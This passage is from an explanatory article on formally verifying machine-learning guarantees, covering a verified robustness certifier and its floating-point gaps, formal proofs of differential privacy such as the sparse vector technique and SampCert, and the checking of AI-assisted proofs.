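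The proof rules out GloRo's comparison bug, which let tied classes drop out of the check. The Dafny code refuses an input if L · r is at least as large as the margin over any other class. When two classes tie, the margin is 0, so the code refuses at every radius. Dafny would have rejected a version that skipped tied classes, because that version would not have met the specification.

It also rules out norm estimates that are too low. The certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's norm from above. To keep the numbers manageable, it rescales the matrix at each step and truncates every entry to 16 decimal places. Truncation could make the estimate too low, so it calculates how much it has discarded and adds that to the bound. In the small example where GloRo's estimate was 6% too low, the verified bound is about 0.1% too high.

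Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors inside the certifier. Dafny compiles real numbers to exact fractions, so a proof about real numbers applies directly to the running code. Most square roots are not fractions, so the program approximates them. It starts with an estimate s at or above √x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of s and x/s, which is never below √x. For x = 2, starting from 2, the estimates are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, while the true root is about 1.414214. Stopping early slightly overestimates the root, which is the safe direction.

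For a network with tiny weights, GloRo had rounded the Lipschitz constant to 0. The true constant is about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, while the verified program's bound is 7.3 × 10⁻¹². This bound is far too high, but the error can only make the certifier certify fewer inputs.

Tobler and colleagues took several textbook facts as axioms instead of proving them, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that a matrix's norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm. Their certifier handles only networks with fully connected layers and no biases (constants added to a layer's outputs).

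### False certificates from the verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues had acknowledged that their specification describes a network in real arithmetic. It was unclear whether this mattered in practice, because a Lipschitz check usually overestimates how far the margin can fall, and the overestimate might have been large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

Murray tested this on the three networks from the original experiments, which classify MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. One search looked for any pair of inputs that the network classifies differently although the certifier certifies one of them at a radius that includes the other. It found such pairs for all three networks and stopped at 30 for each. The radii depend on the precision in which the network runs:

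| Network's arithmetic | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Murray rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the search can't explain the results. But nobody would ask for a certificate at a radius of a millionth, since the standard radii for these networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141.

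A more realistic search used those standard radii and ordinary test images in 32-bit arithmetic. It allowed only altered images that a normal image file can store. It found no false certificates for the three networks, but the search can miss counterexamples, so this doesn't prove there are none.

The result changed when Murray altered the networks to add a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But floating point rounds large numbers coarsely (neighboring 32-bit numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart), and the rounding errors remain after the constant's effect is subtracted. These errors were about a million times larger than in the original networks.

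| Altered network | Radius | Certified images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed some. The problem is hard to detect from accuracy. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the other two lost less than two percentage points.

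The Dafny proof doesn't strictly cover the altered networks, because its specification has no biases. This gap is minor, since adding a constant doesn't affect how fast the scores change, and Tobler and colleagues expected biases to be easy to include. The false certificates at tiny radii came from networks without biases. None of these results contradicts the theorem, but the false certificates would have misled a user who relied on them.

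### A proof that includes the network's rounding

Raising the Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. A floating-point network therefore does not, in general, have a Lipschitz constant.

Murray's repair keeps the constant for the ideal network and bounds the rounding separately. Let m(x) be the exact margin over some rival class and m̂(x) the margin that the computer gets. Let E₁ be the largest possible difference between the two at the certified input x, and E₂ the largest possible difference anywhere within the radius r. For any x′ within that radius,

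m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − L · r − E₂ ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − L · r − E₂.

The argument moves from the computer's margin at x′ to the exact one, uses the Lipschitz constant there, and then moves back to the computer's margin at x. Each move between the two kinds of arithmetic has a cost, so the check becomes

m̂(x) > L · r + E₁ + E₂ for every rival.

With a margin of 1.8, L = 4 and r = 0.3, the old check passes with 0.6 to spare. The new check passes only if the two rounding terms total less than 0.6.

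To find these terms, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. If a layer's input can be wrong by D, its output can be wrong by at most

αD + β,

where α is slightly more than the layer's norm and β covers the layer's own rounding. With α = 2 and β = 10⁻⁶ at every layer, the possible error is 10⁻⁶ after one layer, 3 × 10⁻⁶ after two and 7 × 10⁻⁶ after three. The formula fails if a number becomes too large for the format, so the certifier has to rule that out at each layer before it moves to the next.

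The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, including all 598 from the altered networks. But it certified nothing for those networks at the standard radii, so although this test shows that the certifier is safe, it doesn't show that the certifier can tell good certificates from bad ones on such networks.

On normally trained networks, the new check rejects few additional images, except on CIFAR-10. There, the share of images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. Murray raised it to 27.52% by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring how far the two versions differ, instead of assuming the worst case throughout. The drop was large because CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the radius, which makes the worst-case rounding bounds large compared with the margin that the check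 requires. Network size was not the cause, since a network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point on handwritten characters.

The repair also made the calculation much faster. For CIFAR-10, Tobler and colleagues had used exact fractions, which took about 19 hours on a laptop. Murray ran the slow part of Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, added a proven bound on its rounding error, and finished in 19.5 seconds.

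### What the repair still takes on trust

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, and the proof depends on ten axioms specific to it and six from Rocq's standard library. Those ten axioms assume that a matrix norm exists and has nine standard properties. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem uses, so a reader can confirm that the proof assumes nothing else.

A reader still has to judge whether the axioms are true, and that can depend on the norm. One axiom is that turning a matrix's rows into columns leaves its norm unchanged. This is true for the norm that goes with Euclidean distance. Murray also wants to support a distance defined as the largest change to any one input number, and the axiom is false for the matching norm, which is the largest row total of absolute values. For example, a matrix with the single row (1, 1) has a norm of 2, but turning the row into a column reduces it to 1. If someone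 reused the axiom for this norm, a proof checker would still accept whatever followed from it.

The experiments used a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which has no formal proof. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part gives exactly the same results as the verified Dafny certifier on the three image networks. The new parts, which handle floating point, had only a careful audit. GloRo's bugs were in code of this kind. The Dafny proof covers its certifier's code and the Rocq proof covers the network's rounding, but neither covers both.

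The Rocq proof also assumes that the computer follows the usual rules for floating-point arithmetic. Murray found that TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, breaks one of these rules in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic by replacing extremely small numbers with 0. The experiments therefore ran the networks with simpler code. Murray extended the theory to machines that behave like TensorFlow, but only with a pen-and-paper proof. The theory still does not cover operations that combine several steps into one, or code written for particular chips.

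### The sparse vector technique in a proof assistant

Machine-checked proofs did not expose the four faulty versions of the sparse vector technique. When those versions appeared, between 2011 and 2015, the available tools proved privacy by adding up the privacy loss from each step. For this algorithm, that total grows with the number of queries, which the technique is designed to avoid.

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, gave the first formal proof that avoids this. They had long believed that such algorithms were out of reach for their methods. Their proof imagines two runs of the algorithm side by side, on neighboring datasets D and D′, and links the random noise in one run to the noise in the other. Two rules are enough here:

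- Both runs may use the same noise at no privacy cost. The noisy values then differ by exactly as much as the true ones.
- One run may use noise shifted by a distance k. If the noise has scale 1/ε′, this costs kε′.

The algorithm has a fixed list of queries with sensitivity 1 and reports the first one above a threshold. It adds noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and 4/ε to each answer. As in the proof by hand, the threshold on D′ rises by 1 and the query that passes has to make up a gap of 2. Each of these shifts adds ε/2 to the privacy loss. The earlier queries have the same noise in both runs, which adds nothing, so the total is ε for any number of queries.

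Barthe and colleagues checked the proof in an experimental version of EasyCrypt, a proof assistant. Such a proof shifts the threshold once for the whole outcome, so it cannot use the false argument behind three of the faulty versions, which moved the threshold up for some answers and down for others.

The proof covers one version of the technique, which allows k positive answers by running the algorithm k times, and it adds up the privacy loss from each run. The threshold therefore gets fresh noise each time, as in the private version from Dwork and Roth's textbook. The proof also uses whole-number noise and assumes that the analyst chooses all the queries in advance. A follow-up, *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016), covers analysts who choose each query after seeing earlier answers and proves a better bound on the total privacy loss.

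None of these proofs is about a program that anyone runs on real data, so they would not have revealed a coding mistake such as a missing limit on the number of positive answers.

### SampCert and its verified noise

In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, researchers at Amazon and New York University describe SampCert, a privacy library written in Lean that connects proofs to running code. It contains proofs of the basic theorems of differential privacy, such as composition, and programs that draw whole-number versions of Laplace and Gaussian noise. The proofs establish the exact probability of every possible noise value, so the gaps that Mironov found in floating-point noise can't occur.

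Its private histogram is a good example of how such a proof works. A histogram counts how many records fall into each of n groups. In Lean, the proof shows that

- one person can change the count in a group by at most 1;
- with the right amount of noise, each count therefore uses ε/n of the privacy budget;
- the n counts together use ε.

Using the theorem about noise requires first proving the sensitivity. NIST's faulty program, which released twice a count but added noise for a sensitivity of 1, would fail at this step because nobody can prove that a doubled count changes by at most 1.

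Amazon Web Services uses only the noise generators from SampCert. The library's private queries are also executable, but they would have been harder to fit into Amazon's existing system, which is part of a heavily optimized database. The verified code therefore relies on a sensitivity that it receives from other code and cannot check. A verified noise generator would have prevented few of the bugs found in the 2026 audit of 12 libraries, because most of them involved wrong sensitivities, missing noise or settings that depended on private data.

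Lean can't directly run the probability distributions in the proofs, so some unverified code is unavoidable. One way to run SampCert relies on 57 lines of C++ that perform five simple operations, such as reading a random byte from the operating system. Amazon's version instead uses code translated automatically from Lean to Dafny and then to Python, so users have to trust the translation as well as the operating system's random numbers.

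The proofs also made the code faster. SampCert has two methods of drawing Laplace noise, one quicker at small scales and the other at large ones. Its developers proved that both give the same distribution, so the program can switch between them without affecting privacy. It ran more than twice as fast as a Python program by the researchers who had designed the Gaussian algorithm.

SampCert's theorems cover only the output, not the running time. Jin and colleagues had already shown that two generators of whole-number noise leak information through the time they take, and SampCert's developers list timing as future work. They also leave out floating-point noise, because Lean has little support for reasoning about it and such noise rarely has a simple formula for its probabilities. A separate Isabelle library by Sato and Minamide covers continuous noise but contains no runnable programs.

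### Checking a verifier's answer instead of its code

General neural network verifiers are much larger than GloRo, and Tobler and colleagues consider it prohibitive to prove the code of many of them correct. Instead, an unverified tool can write down its proof for a small program to check, so that only the small program has to be correct. The organizers of the verifier competition hope to require this one day. Tobler and colleagues' own design follows the same idea in that any code may train the network, because the verified certifier checks the trained result.

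A tiny network shows what a written proof could look like. Its input x lies between 0 and 0.5, its only neuron computes h = 2x + 1, and the margin is m = 3 − h. The answer would change only if m were 0 or less. The verifier can record that substituting the formula for h and using twice the limit x ≤ 0.5 gives

m = 3 − (2x + 1) = 2 − 2x ≥ 1.

Finding the right combination of limits in a real network can take a long search, but a program can check it using only addition and multiplication on exact fractions. Many networks have neurons that output 0 whenever their input is negative, so the verifier may have to treat negative and positive inputs as separate cases. The checker then has to confirm that the proof covers every case. If the verifier skipped a case or used a wrong limit, its proof would fail the check.

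The number of cases can double with each such neuron, so the proofs can become very long. The checker also needs its own correct representation of the network. If it made the same mistake in handling average pooling as auto_LiRPA, the library behind two of the leading verifiers, it would accept the same false proofs. If the checker uses real arithmetic, its approval doesn't cover the rounding in a deployed network.

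### The cost of a proof

Tobler and colleagues write that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. The figure comes from earlier work on the core of an operating system, not from their own measurements, so it is only a rough guide to the effort required for machine learning tools.

SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof. About 3,000 establish the basic properties of a single alternative definition of privacy, suited to Gaussian noise. The proof for the private histogram takes fewer than 50 because it can use results already proved in the library. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the Fourier analysis needed for the Gaussian noise proof. A research group that wants to verify one new algorithm would need to do far less work than SampCert's developers did, if the algorithm fits the existing definitions.

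AI has quickly changed how much work machine-checked proofs take. Murray, who wrote the 2026 paper alone, used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout. The main ideas came out of discussions with these systems, first as ordinary mathematics and then in Rocq. The systems also helped develop the formal proofs and wrote the Python program. Murray mainly checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, since Rocq checks the proof steps.

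Other projects have used AI for much larger proofs. In a 2026 talk, *Lean*, the language's chief architect, De Moura, said that an AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reported that an internal Anthropic model had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, about a thousand times as many as SampCert has.

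These examples suggest that formal proofs will soon take too little human work to justify publishing a privacy or robustness theorem without one. The proofs of the theorems behind GloRo and DP-SGD are short compared with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is less clear how much AI will help verify the surrounding code, because someone first has to specify what that code should do.

### Checking what an AI has proved

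Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what the accompanying paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines this problem in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper.

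The 38 papers may still be correct. Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail a careful check, and the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a theorem could easily assume that the code covers more than it does.

A formal statement can also be subtly wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless, because nobody could prove the false statement. A wrong definition that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

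SampCert defines differential privacy as a limit on a ratio. The probability of a set of outputs on one dataset, divided by its probability on a neighboring dataset, must be at most e^ε. If a program publishes the raw data, some outputs are certain on one dataset and impossible on the other, so the ratio is 1/0. SampCert uses a number system in which 1/0 is infinite, so the program correctly fails the definition. With Lean's ordinary real numbers, dividing by zero gives 0 by convention. The same formula would then count the program as perfectly private, and Lean would accept a correct proof of that claim.

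Reading the definitions is manageable for a small library but can become a large job. Xena describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The AI's success in proving the statement is the strongest evidence that it is right. A successful proof is weaker evidence for a privacy theorem, because a definition that is too permissive also makes the proof succeed.

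People also have to run the check themselves. Xena's author ran out of memory while compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and made no claims about it until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean can also have bugs, and Xena mentions one that affected its soundness, so even a proof that compiles is not absolutely certain.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI-written proofs but warn against calls to formalize everything as fast as possible, because they expect a rushed effort to do lasting damage. In machine learning, rushing could also lead developers to reuse a library's definitions and axioms without reading them, as two neural network verifiers reused the same faulty code for calculating bounds.

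Someone also has to check that the assumptions behind a machine learning guarantee hold in practice. A proof checker could accept the theorem behind Soft-SPIBB's safety claim even though the theorem's assumption fails in ordinary problems. It could also accept a theorem about DP-SGD that assumes Poisson sampling even though the training code shuffles the data instead. Writing the program in the proof language removes part of the gap between theorem and code. According to de Moura, Lean uses the same language for code and proofs, so a theorem can be about the program itself. The proof still has to cover the code that loads the data and the arithmetic of the machine that trains the model.
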